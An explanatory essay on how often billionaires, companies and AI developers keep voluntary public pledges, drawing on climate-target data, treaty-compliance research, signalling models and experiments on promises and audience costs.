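# How often powerful actors keep voluntary public pledges, and what follows when they don't

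## What a voluntary public pledge is and how to tell whether it was kept

A voluntary public pledge is a promise about future conduct that a person or organisation makes in public without being legally required to. Those who put their names to a pledge are its signatories. Billionaires pledge to give away their fortunes, large companies to cut their greenhouse gas emissions, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Governments also ask for such promises, particularly in AI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) observes that much of global AI policy centres on voluntary action by major companies.

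A pledge differs from a contract, such as a gift agreement between a donor and a hospital, because as a rule nobody can sue over a broken pledge. When Bill Gates and Warren Buffett asked American billionaires to promise half their wealth to charity, they called it "a moral commitment to give, not a legal contract" (The Christian Science Monitor, *Bill Gates, Warren Buffett ask billionaires to pledge*). A pledge also differs from a law, such as the European Union's AI Act, which applies to every company within its reach, whether or not the company agreed to it. A forecast commits nobody to anything. If an airline expects its emissions to fall as old aircraft retire, and they don't, its forecast was wrong but it hasn't broken a pledge. Statements of values are harder to distinguish from pledges because the two often appear together. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy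 AI* (2023) begins with a duty to "do right by the public", which doesn't require any particular act, and later lists things a company will do, such as publishing a report with each significant new model.

Four pledges, or groups of pledges, have drawn enough outside scrutiny to be checked. The Giving Pledge is a promise by billionaires to give most of their wealth to charity in their lifetimes or wills. Buffett, Gates and Melinda French Gates founded it in 2010 with 40 American signatories, and it had more than 250 from 30 countries in November 2025, according to its *Frequently asked questions* page. Corporate climate targets are promises by individual companies to cut emissions by a stated share, or to net zero, by a stated year. By the end of 2022, 3,904 companies had set emissions targets, according to *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang,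 Kim and Lu, 2025). The White House commitments are eight promises about testing, securing and reporting on AI models, which the Biden administration obtained from seven companies in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France (text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). A safety framework is a document in which a developer says how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do if those risks pass set limits.

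### Possible outcomes

Some pledges are clearly kept or clearly missed. Chuck Feeney, who signed the Giving Pledge, kept his promise by giving away his entire wealth of more than $8 billion while he was alive. Jiang and colleagues note that FedEx and Kraft Heinz acknowledged in their own sustainability reports that they had missed emissions targets due in 2020.

A disappeared pledge is one whose maker stops reporting on it before it falls due, so nobody publishes an outcome. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reported that Finnair, the Finnish national airline, had an emissions target for 2020 but did not mention it in its financial statements when that year came. By then the airline had announced two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. Its 2020 promise therefore also looks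 like a rewritten pledge, one whose maker changes the terms, openly or quietly, before anyone holds it to them. A withdrawn pledge is one whose maker announces that it no longer intends to do what it promised, which at least leaves a dated statement that others can dispute.

The remaining pledges are not yet due. They include every climate target for 2030 or 2050 and the promise of any living Giving Pledge signatory who has not yet given away most of their wealth. A signatory can fulfill that promise through a will, so it falls due only at death. Buffett's fell due on December 1, 2026. He had given away at least $66 billion in stock, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Warren Buffett, Legendary Investor and Philanthropist, Dies at 96* (2026), and left plans for his three children to distribute all his remaining Berkshire Hathaway shares to charity. What happens to those shares now depends on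 the children.

The rules for sorting real cases into these categories matter. Jiang and colleagues used the annual survey run by CDP, a body that collects climate data from companies. They counted a 2020 target as achieved if the company's latest report on it showed 100% progress or the status "achieved", even if that report came before 2020. A target counted as failed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 and had fallen short. It counted as disappeared if the last report on it came before 2021 and showed it unfinished. Many companies had several targets. One failed target made the whole company a failure, while a company counted as disappeared only if it had no achieved or failed targets. A company that met one target and silently dropped another could therefore count as an achiever. The researchers left out companies that had stopped answering the CDP survey. Their disappeared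 group includes both companies that quietly deleted a target and companies that replaced it with a more ambitious one.

AI companies' pledges often have no final figure to check. Wang and colleagues divided the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator. A company could score zero on an indicator because it did nothing or because it did the work but published nothing about it. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the signatories had not promised to publish such evidence, so a low score is weaker evidence of a broken promise than a missed emissions target.

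### The denominator

A fulfilment rate is the share of pledges that their makers kept, and it means little without knowing which pledges were counted. In a hypothetical set of 100 pledges, the makers kept 50 and openly missed 10. Another 25 disappeared and their due dates have since passed, while the remaining 15 are not yet due.

| The 50 kept pledges as a share of | Calculation | Fulfilment rate |
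|---|---|---|
| all pledges made | 50 ÷ 100 | 50% |
| pledges that have fallen due | 50 ÷ 85 | 59% |
| pledges with a published outcome | 50 ÷ 60 | 83% |

All three calculations are correct, but the 50% counts pledges that are not yet due as if they had been broken. The 83% is worse because it leaves out pledges whose makers stopped reporting. If the 10 makers who reported failure had also stopped reporting, the rate would have risen to 100% without anyone behaving better. The 59% counts every pledge that disappeared as broken. Some of those makers may have kept their pledges without announcing it, and if all 25 had, the rate would be 75 out of 85, or 88%. We can say only that makers in this invented set kept between 59% and 88% of the pledges that fell due. Narrowing that range requires evidence from outside the makers' own announcements.

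The share of pledges kept also depends on whether rewritten ones count. If 8 of the 50 successes came after the maker had loosened the terms, the share kept as originally worded drops to 42 out of 85, or 49%. Pledges also differ in size. Suppose each of the 50 kept promises was worth $1 billion and each of the 10 missed ones $20 billion. Makers with a known outcome would then have kept 83% of their promises but delivered only 20% of the money, $50 billion of $250 billion.

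### Compliance and effect

Even if every pledge were kept, the pledges might not have changed what anyone did. Compliance means doing what one pledged, while effect means doing something one would not have done without the pledge. Suppose a company pledges to cut its emissions by 20%, cuts them by 22%, and would have cut them by 21% anyway because it was closing an old coal boiler. It complied, and the pledge added one percentage point to its cut. Now suppose a rival pledges a 50% cut, achieves 40%, and would have achieved 10% without the pledge. The rival broke its pledge, but the pledge added 30 percentage points to its cut.

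Nobody can observe what a signatory would have done without signing, so researchers must estimate it, usually from the behaviour of those who did not sign. This comparison is vulnerable to selection bias because signatories may already have been doing, or planning, what they promise. Buffett, for example, had pledged the vast majority of his wealth before the Giving Pledge existed, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has the Giving Pledge Changed Giving?*, so his giving is weak evidence of what the Pledge changed. Companies with 2020 emissions targets were larger by market value and had better environmental records than other companies in the CDP survey. Wang and colleagues found that the first companies to sign the White House commitments outscored those that joined two months later, and suspected that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

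Political scientists have debated this problem for decades in the study of treaties. Treaties, unlike pledges, are legally binding, but states can often break them without much punishment, so the comparison is useful. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does harm. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than they used to, and at fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to write, and Downs and his colleagues argued that compliance is high mainly because most treaties require only modest departures from what states would have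 done anyway. They called the size of that departure the depth of cooperation. Pledges vary in depth in the same sense, and a high fulfilment rate is less of an achievement when the pledges are shallow.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested the point on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which a state undertakes not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary trade. She compared the usual method, setting signatories beside non-signatories, to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. Among states that eventually signed, the share imposing restrictions fell from 70% to 31% starting about four years *before* signature. The Fund also tended to urge states to sign once they had lifted their restrictions. Von Stein concluded that the commitment had little constraining power of its own.

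Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain the governments that sign it. A government that plans to sign has good reason to start complying early if it fears the embarrassment of breaking its word soon afterwards, and the early improvement is then partly due to the treaty. They also argued that even von Stein's corrected estimate left signatories about 13 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, compared with 27 in Simmons's original work, and they found an effect close to the original when they matched signatories with similar non-signatories. The point about timing also applies to pledges. If a company improves in the two years before it signs, outsiders cannot tell from the dates alone whether it signed because it had improved or improved because it was going to sign. They would need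 to know why it changed, which signatories rarely publish. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments require companies to report what they did under each one, partly so that outsiders could judge whether the companies had changed course.

### Design features

Seven features of a pledge plausibly affect whether its maker keeps it, or whether anyone can tell: how specific it is, whether it has a deadline, whether a third party tracks it, how much of the maker's reputation is at stake, what the maker must give up to keep it, whether the maker can keep it alone, and how easily the maker can change its terms.

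Specificity is how far a pledge's wording lets an outsider decide whether it was kept. Specific wording makes clear what the maker will do, how much, by when, and what evidence will show it. If an AI company promises to "give independent experts meaningful access to our models", it could arguably keep that promise by giving one sympathetic professor a demonstration. A more specific promise would be that "at least 30 days before releasing any new flagship model, we will give two outside testing organisations access to it, and we will publish their full findings on the day of release". Anyone could check that against the dates and the published findings. Real pledges mostly fall between these two examples, and specificity can vary within a single document. The sixth White House commitment, to publish reports on significant new models that include safety evaluations and limitations, is fairly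 easy to check. The seventh commits companies to "protecting children" and "empowering trust and safety teams", but doesn't indicate how much of either is enough. When two of Wang and colleagues scored the same companies separately, they disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 judgements, and ambiguous wording was a core reason. Climate targets can also be ambiguous, since a company may not make clear whether it will cut its emissions or pay for offsets elsewhere. According to Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025), this blurs the line between decarbonisation and attempted compensation.

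A deadline sets the date by which a pledge must be kept. The Seoul signatories had a deadline for their safety frameworks. The White House commitments last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force, but they have no due date, so anyone judging them has to choose a date on which to assess them.

Third-party tracking means that someone other than the maker regularly checks progress and publishes the result. The Giving Pledge disclaims this role, describing itself as "not an oversight organization". On the day of the first White House announcement, PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but didn't detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. CDP collects climate figures every year, but the companies supply them. Reputational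 stakes are what the maker stands to lose if customers, staff, investors, officials or peers see it break its word. Tracking matters partly because these groups can't react to a breach they don't know about.

Keeping one part of a pledge can demand far more of its maker than keeping another. Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time, but the same Seoul text also commits a company "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds, which could mean giving up a product after paying to build it. A company's record of publishing frameworks is therefore poor evidence of whether it would withhold a risky model.

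Keeping a pledge sometimes depends on things the signatory doesn't control. Feeney could give his money away without anyone's help, but FedEx, explaining the difficulty of meeting emissions targets, pointed to the limited supply of sustainable aviation fuel. The school of treaty scholars that Downs and colleagues criticised attributes most non-compliance to causes of this kind and to ambiguous wording, and sees deliberate cheating as rare. If that is right for pledges too, better wording and practical help would improve compliance more than shaming would.

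The last feature is how easily the signatory, or whoever drafted the pledge, can change the terms. Changes can strengthen a pledge as well as weaken it. The July 2023 White House text covered only models more powerful than the current industry frontier, whereas the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version, covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. A smaller developer whose new model beat its last one but trailed OpenAI's GPT-4 would therefore have been covered only by the September version. The Seoul text itself provides that signatories' approaches "may evolve", as long as they publish updates with their reasons. Each company also sets the thresholds in its own safety framework, so it could raise one as its models approach it, explain why in public, and arguably still comply with the Seoul commitments.

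## Why an actor would keep a promise nobody can enforce

A pledge is easy to make. Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) gives the standard account of what such messages can convey. In its model, a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't chooses a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. The sender never reports the exact fact, only a range that contains it, and under some further assumptions the message is more informative when the two sides want similar things. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, full honesty is possible if their interests coincide, while a receiver whose loss is the sender's gain might as well ignore the message.

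Only the signatory of a pledge knows what it intends to do. An AI company that wants officials to leave it alone would overstate its testing plans if they asked for a figure, so officials may not be able to believe anything more precise than a phrase like "robust testing". If breaking a pledge carries no penalty, anyone who gains from looking responsible should sign, the wording should be vague, and the signatories who comply should be those who already wanted to do what they pledged.

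### Costs that make a promise believable

A message tells the listener more if insincere people find it hard to send. Spence (1973) worked this out in *Job Market Signaling* for employers who can't see how productive an applicant is. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5, and it makes nobody more productive. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, the less productive workers would net only 0.5 by studying, so they take the 1. The more productive workers net 1.25 by studying, so they study, and the employer can tell the groups apart. If the employer required only 0.8 units, both groups would study and the employer couldn't tell them apart by their education.

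Signing a pledge resembles the second case, since signing is about as easy for the insincere as for the sincere. The two groups differ in what happens after they sign. Spence deliberately left that out of his analysis, because his job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. Billionaires and large companies can build one, because people deal with them repeatedly.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a company would deliver the quality it had promised if no court could force it to. They assumed that its managers put no value on honesty for its own sake, and that a cheated customer immediately tells all the others, who stop buying. Even then, the company cheats if competition has driven the price down to cost, because it has no future profit to lose. It keeps its promise only if the future profits it would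 forfeit are worth more today than the one-off gain from cheating. At an interest rate of 5%, an extra profit of $10 million a year is worth $200 million now, so the company would resist a gain of $150 million from cheating but not one of $250 million. On this account, the pledges most likely to survive belong to companies with valuable names and a long future to protect. The incentive is weaker for a company that expects its next product to decide who wins the market, because it has less future profit to lose.

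This argument depends heavily on everyone hearing about the cheating. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) drops that assumption in a model of medieval merchants who seldom met the same partner twice. Reputation can still keep such traders honest if each can find out how a new partner treated the last one. In the model, a private judge with no power to seize goods provides this information by keeping a record of who cheated and didn't pay damages. Merchants who don't consult the record before trading lose the right to bring a dispute. The model drew on the Champagne fairs, but *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie) found that public institutions enforced contracts there. The fairs are therefore poor evidence that record-keeping alone is enough, though the model's reasoning about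 information doesn't depend on them.

Political scientists have a similar idea about leaders who answer to voters. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis in which a leader who backs down suffers political losses at home, which grow as the public confrontation goes on. He called these losses audience costs. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, which makes its threats more credible. His *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes sinking costs, such as paying to mobilise troops, from tying hands, which hurts a leader only if the leader fails to follow through. A billionaire who hands over $1 billion on the day of signing a pledge sinks a cost, while one who only signs ties their hands, if anyone is watching. Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either signal, which for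 pledges would mean that everybody who signs complies, but he acknowledged that real leaders don't always fit the model.

Researchers disagree about how large audience costs are in practice. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, found them across a wide range of conditions in survey experiments, but Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any. By contrast, *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates from disputes between 1993 and 2007 that higher audience costs make a country stand firm in 78% of pairings. This estimate comes from fitting a model in which audience costs exist, so it can't directly rebut the historical cases.

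Two of Snyder and Borghard's objections carry over to pledges. They argued that audiences care more about the substance of a policy than about whether a leader's deeds match the leader's words. An AI company that released a dangerous model would face anger even if it had never promised to test the model, so only the additional anger at the broken promise gives the pledge any force. They also found that leaders prefer ambiguous threats and find inventive ways to escape them. A leader can argue that the threat didn't cover the opponent's action, or that some small gesture, such as boycotting the Olympics, has already carried it out. A company that promised a safety report with each significant new model could similarly avoid publishing one by calling its latest release an update.

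### Promises that keep a law away

Companies may also restrain themselves to keep consumers from campaigning for a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats a law as something consumers must spend time and money to obtain, so companies can do just enough voluntarily that a campaign isn't worth it. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to consumers and campaigning for it would take time and money worth 4. If companies voluntarily make improvements worth 7, the law would add only 3, so nobody campaigns. Maxwell and his colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases when that threat rose.

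In the experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter regulation, most strongly when every company in the industry joined. If companies pledge to head off regulation, they should sign when a law looks likely, want their rivals to sign too, and comply for as long as the threat lasts. But if the announcement alone dissuades officials, the companies don't need to comply. The White House commitments fit this pattern in one respect, because they expire once comparable regulation takes effect. A signatory that came to believe no such regulation was coming would lose one of its reasons for honouring them.

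### A simple model

All these theories except cheap talk compare what an actor loses by keeping its word with what it loses by getting out of it. A small model can express this comparison, though it leaves out a good deal.

An actor that keeps its pledge loses c. If others see it break the pledge, it loses L, which includes customers, staff, goodwill and the effects of any stricter law that follows. If it quietly lets the pledge lapse, it loses dL on average, where d is the chance that someone notices and can show that the pledge was due. If it rewrites the pledge, it loses r. The actor chooses the option with the smallest loss, so it keeps the pledge only if c is less than both dL and r. The table uses c = 40 and L = 100.

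| Situation | Keep | Lapse quietly | Rewrite | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.2, terms fixed | 40 | 20 | not possible | lapse |
| d = 0.5, terms fixed | 40 | 50 | not possible | keep |
| d = 0.5, r = 15 | 40 | 50 | 15 | rewrite |

The actor keeps the pledge once d passes 0.4, because lapsing would then leave it worse off than complying. But raising d doesn't secure compliance if rewriting the pledge would do the actor little harm. When r is 15, for example, the actor would change the terms even if d rose to 1.

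Specific wording and third-party tracking both raise d, and the effect of each depends on the other. If a tracker notices 80% of lapses but the wording is so loose that it can prove only a quarter of those, d is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2. A tracker that noticed every lapse would raise d only to 0.25, while wording tight enough for the original tracker to prove five-eighths of the lapses it notices would raise d to 0.5. A deadline also helps, because without one it is hard to show that a pledge was due. Reputational stakes raise L. Freedom to amend the terms, which the Seoul commitments largely allow, lowers r.

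The same quantities affect who signs. Suppose two companies would each gain 30 from signing, but keeping the pledge would cost one of them 20 and the other 90. If d is 0.5 and the terms are fixed, the first company signs and complies. The second doesn't sign, because even its cheapest option after signing, a quiet lapse, would cost 50. This is the separation Spence described. If both companies can rewrite the terms for 15, both sign and neither keeps the original terms.

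Companies often draft their own pledges, though, so they partly choose d and r. A company that expects compliance to be expensive has reason to write vaguely and reserve the right to revise. If specific pledges are kept more often, von Stein's selection problem arises again, because the wording may have made signatories comply, or signatories who already meant to comply may have been the ones willing to be specific.

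### Why harsher punishment can produce silence

Critics who push for harsher penalties to get more pledges kept may instead give actors more reason to hide failure. In the model, an actor with d = 0.2 and L = 100 loses 100 by admitting failure and an average of 20 by saying nothing. If campaigners raise L to 150 without making lapses easier to detect, the actor loses 150 by admitting failure and an average of 30 by saying nothing. Silence now reduces its loss by 120 instead of 80, and an actor that would lose 40 by keeping its pledge still doesn't comply. L would have to exceed 200 before it did, and even then only if it couldn't rewrite the pledge. For an airline that can't buy enough sustainable fuel at any price, a harsher penalty affects only whether it reports the failure. Such incentives would explain why some climate targets disappear before they fall due.

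Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, derived a related result for companies' environmental reporting. They defined greenwash as publishing good news while withholding bad news, and their model includes an activist who punishes companies caught doing it. More pressure from the activist reduces greenwash, but it also leads some companies to disclose less, and some with good expected records stop disclosing altogether. They cited BP to show why a company might keep quiet. Activists denounced BP at the 2002 Earth Summit after its frequent claims about fighting global warming, but gave less attention to Exxon, then among the loudest sceptics about climate change.

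Silence is attractive only if the audience gives the company the benefit of the doubt. Lyon and Maxwell cite earlier theory in which a sceptical audience assumes the worst about anything a company leaves out, which forces the company to disclose everything, as long as disclosure is free and the audience knows the company has the information. A tracker could apply this to pledges by listing every unreported target as missed, which would push d towards 1. Some companies would be wrongly listed as missing targets, but they could correct this by publishing their results. This works only if the audience is sceptical too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silent Greenwashing* (2024) gives the example of milk sold without a stated origin. Naive shoppers assume it is French, and wishful thinking leads even sophisticated ones to settle on Spain, so a seller of New Zealand milk can mislead both groups by leaving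 the origin off.

### When rivals don't comply

The cost of restraint also depends on what competitors do. Suppose two AI developers have each pledged to delay new models for extra testing. Waiting costs a developer 40 if its rival also waits, but 70 if the rival releases early and takes its customers. With dL at 50 and the terms fixed, each developer keeps its pledge if it expects the other to (40 is less than 50) and breaks it otherwise (70 is more). It is therefore stable for both to keep their pledges or for both to break them, and a credible rumour that one developer is skipping tests could be enough to move the pair from the first outcome to the second. A developer's place in the race may matter too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely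 to choose the unsafe option.

One option is to promise restraint only for as long as rivals show it. A conditional pledge like this is easier to keep, because its maker never has to hold back alone. It is also weaker, since it stops applying once a rival races ahead, which may be when extra testing matters most. A developer could fully comply with it for years without delaying a single model. A unilateral pause pledge is a developer's promise to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards are inadequate, whatever its competitors do. It demands more, so its maker is more likely to want to break or rewrite it.

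Conditional pledges can still be useful if all the main developers make them and can check on one another. Each would then have some assurance that it will lose 40 by waiting rather than 70. Without such checks, each developer decides for itself whether its rivals have released it from its promise, and outsiders will struggle to show that the pledge was still in force, which corresponds to a low d in the model.

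### What the model leaves out

Some people keep promises because they want to do what they promised, or because they think they should. Klein and Leffler excluded these motives to see what self-interest could achieve alone. Chuck Feeney, who gave away his whole fortune, may have preferred keeping his promise to breaking it (c below zero), in which case he needed no tracker. Under the model, nobody would admit failure while silence had any chance of working, yet FedEx and Kraft Heinz reported their own missed targets. They may have valued candour, or feared that people would punish a concealed failure more than an open one.

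A company's decisions also depend on its staff, who may have joined partly because of the pledge and often learn of a lapse before outsiders do. They can object internally, resign or talk to journalists, which raises both d and L in ways that an outside tracker can't easily measure. Audiences can also disagree. Customers might punish an oil company for abandoning a climate target while its shareholders reward it. If the shareholders' approval matters more to the managers than the customers' anger, L is negative, and better tracking would only make the company more willing to drop the target.

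## Experiments on promises, monitoring and public exposure

If people keep promises only when breaking them would leave them worse off, a promise to an anonymous stranger, with no penalty for breaking it, should not affect how they act. Experiments can test this because the researchers decide who can make a promise, who is watching and what it costs to keep it.

### Promises without a penalty

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) paired students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to play a one-time game. Player A chose whether to trust player B. If A declined, each received $5. If A trusted B, B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or accept $10 and give A a five-in-six chance of $12. An A who received nothing couldn't tell betrayal from bad luck, so B could gain $4 by cheating without A knowing.

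In some sessions B could first send A a written message, which raised the share of Bs who chose the cooperative option from 44% (20 of 45) to 67% (28 of 42). When the researchers paid both players $7 instead of $5 if A declined, messages from B raised the share from 25% to 49%. Messages from A to B made no significant difference.

Of the Bs who could write, 48 made a promise and 79% of them cooperated, compared with 33% of the 43 who made none. As with treaties, that gap could reflect selection, but selection can't raise the total number of cooperators. Across both versions of the game, 34% of Bs cooperated when they couldn't send messages and 57% when they could, so being able to communicate changed what some of them did. They also didn't seem to be trying to impress the researchers. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a rerun under a double-blind procedure, meant to remove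 any concern about an outside observer, with statistically indistinguishable results.

Charness and Dufwenberg attributed the effect to guilt. They argued that people dislike giving others less than those others expect, and that a promise raises expectations. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested this against a simpler explanation, that people want to keep their word. In his experiment, 192 students in Jena, Germany, exchanged messages in pairs, and a random draw then decided which of the two would choose between payoffs, in euros, nearly the same as those in the earlier experiment. He then gave half of the choosers a new partner. The choosers knew about the switch and could read what someone else had told the new partner. The new partners didn't know they had been switched, so they had as much reason to expect cooperation as those who hadn't been.

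Choosers who had made a promise and kept their partner cooperated 73% of the time. Those who had made a promise but were switched to a partner whom another student had made a promise to cooperated 54% of the time, about the same as choosers who had promised nothing and kept their partner (52%). Yet choosers thought that the original and new partners who had received promises had similar expectations. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own promises, beyond any wish not to disappoint others.

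This matters for pledges that outlast the people who made them. A chief executive who inherits a predecessor's climate target is in roughly the position of a switched student, because the public expects something the new executive never promised. Warren Buffett's children are in a similar position, although heirs may feel far more bound by a parent's word than a student does by a stranger's. Vanberg's students also made their promises to one person, who had usually promised the same in return. A public pledge is usually one-sided and addressed to nobody in particular, so it may create a weaker sense of obligation even in the person who signs it.

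### Review by peers

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, studied a process modelled on the Paris climate agreement, in which countries set their own targets and then review one another's progress. They put 195 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of five and gave each student 20 chips, 5 worth 10 cents and 15 worth €1. Each chip contributed paid 5 cents to every member of the group. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20, and each chip beyond 50 cut the chance of that loss by two percentage points. Past that point, contributing a €1 chip was worth an average of 45 cents to the contributor (5 cents plus 2% of €20) and €2.25 to the group. A student therefore did better by keeping it, even though the group did best if everyone contributed everything.

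Each group chose a collective target, its members pledged individual amounts, and they then contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, the students also graded one another from 1 to 6, as in German schools. They did this after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The grades didn't affect anyone's payment.

Review raised targets and pledges more clearly than contributions. Targets were significantly higher when students graded one another after the pledges or at the end, and pledges were at least marginally higher in all three versions with grades. Contributions were not significantly higher in any of them. The largest difference came with grading at the end, when average contributions were 19% higher than without review and the average chance of the €20 loss was 62% instead of 84%. If review had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise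 by chance about one time in nine (P = 0.112). With only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Students who pledged little nearly always gave little, but those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot. When grading came at the end, students gave worse marks to those who had pledged more among people who contributed the same amount, so overpromising carried a small social penalty.

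These results show why a fulfilment rate can mislead when someone is tracking pledges. Suppose a student would pledge 16 chips and give 12 without review, but pledge 18 and give 13 with it. Review would lower the share of the pledge delivered from 75% to 72%, even though the group would receive one more chip.

Every group saw all its members' pledges and contributions, including the groups that gave no grades, so the experiment is less informative about the value of transparency. It measured what open approval or disapproval adds once everyone knows what was pledged and contributed. Third-party trackers of real pledges often have to establish those facts first. Barrett and Dannenberg also pointed out that real climate pledges come in different units and are hard to compare, while their students all pledged chips.

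### Exposure to neighbours

*Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (Gerber, Green and Larimer, 2008) reports a field experiment on whether people vote more when they learn that others will see their voting record. Before Michigan's primary election in August 2006, the researchers sent letters to about 80,000 households and none to a control group of about 100,000. Turnout was 29.7% in the control group and 31.5% among people whose letter only urged them to do their civic duty. It reached 34.5% when the letter listed the household's own voting record, and 37.8% when it also listed the neighbours' records and said that an updated list would follow after the election. The threat of exposure to neighbours raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points, more than four times as much as the appeal to duty.

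Nobody in this experiment had promised to vote, so it shows the effect of exposure without a pledge. Voting also takes little time, and official records show whether someone did it. Publishing a safety framework by a set date is similar in both respects. Testing a model "robustly" is different, because no official record shows whether a company did it, and the company can dispute any tracker's verdict. The timing of the letters probably mattered too, since people received them while they could still vote. A tracker that reports on a climate target after the deadline can influence the company beforehand only if the company knows the report is coming.

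### How audiences react to broken promises

Political scientists have studied public reactions to broken commitments mostly through imaginary military crises. In Tomz's survey experiments, the penalty for backing down grew as the leader escalated the crisis and was especially evident among politically active citizens. Levy, McKoy and colleagues extended this work in *Backing Out or Backing In?* to promises of restraint, which are closer to many corporate pledges. In 2014 they recruited 2,226 people online and told them that one country had invaded another. In the scenario, the US president either threatened to send forces if the attack continued or said the United States would stay out. Different respondents then read different endings.

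| President's first statement | What the president then did | Respondents who approved |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Threatened to send forces | Stayed out | 29% |
| Threatened to send forces | Stayed out after new information | 65% |
| Threatened to send forces | Sent forces | 53% |
| Would stay out | Sent forces | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent forces after new information | 51% |

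Dropping a threat to send forces lowered approval by 22 percentage points compared with staying out all along. Breaking a promise to stay out lowered it by 12 points compared with sending forces as threatened. One explanation Levy and colleagues offered is that the threat was more specific. It stated what would trigger action, whereas respondents may have taken the promise to stay out to mean only "at this time". They didn't test this by varying the wording, but if they are right, breaking a vague pledge loses less approval because the audience assumes exceptions that the pledge didn't state.

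The rows with new information are the closest these experiments come to a rewritten pledge. Respondents in those groups read that the president had received information favouring the change of course and that military experts agreed. This nearly eliminated the penalty for breaking the promise to stay out. A president who dropped a threat for this reason was even more popular than one who had never made it. In a follow-up survey, the information and the experts' agreement each reduced the penalty on its own. An AI company that loosens its safety framework could likewise say that new research shows the original threshold was too cautious. It would probably be judged less generously, though, because the survey presented the president's reasons as facts and included no critics to dispute them.

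The basic penalty for backing down extends beyond Americans. It appeared in early 2023 among respondents in all seven democracies surveyed, including Brazil, India and Nigeria, although the average effect was only about half the original estimate. But Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argued in *Decomposing Audience Costs* that audiences punish leaders partly for threatening force in the first place, so the 22-point drop may overstate the penalty for inconsistency. Similarly, investors who sell a company's shares after it abandons a climate target may have disliked the target all along.

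Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) questions whether citizens disapprove of abandoned threats because they want to protect their own country's reputation. In the surveys it describes, Americans marked down foreign leaders as well as the US president for abandoning threats. This is mildly encouraging for pledges, because it suggests that people can object to a broken commitment even if they have no stake in the reputation of whoever made it. But respondents could disapprove without giving anything up, and the surveys didn't measure whether they would act on their disapproval.

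### From students and voters to boards and billionaires

None of the participants in these experiments was deciding on behalf of a company. The students who kept their word gave up $4 or €4, and the researchers didn't raise that amount to see when promises would stop affecting behavior. A developer that withholds a finished AI model might forgo billions of dollars, much of it belonging to investors who promised nothing. The experiments therefore show that some people want to keep their word, but not whether that wish would outweigh such a large loss.

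Organisations also divide responsibility for a promise. One executive may announce a pledge, another may control its budget, and a board may vote to abandon it years later. Vanberg's results suggest that people feel bound mainly by promises they made themselves, so those who make the final decision may feel only weakly bound. Signatories of the Giving Pledge are more like the students, since they promise in their own names and control their own money. But they can put off most of their giving until death, while the students had to choose within the session.

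The students couldn't reword their promises either. Once B had promised to cooperate, B could only keep the promise or break it, and Barrett and Dannenberg's students couldn't revise a pledge after seeing what others gave. Companies can usually reword theirs, perhaps without anyone on the board feeling dishonest, so they may keep to the original wording less often than the laboratory results suggest.

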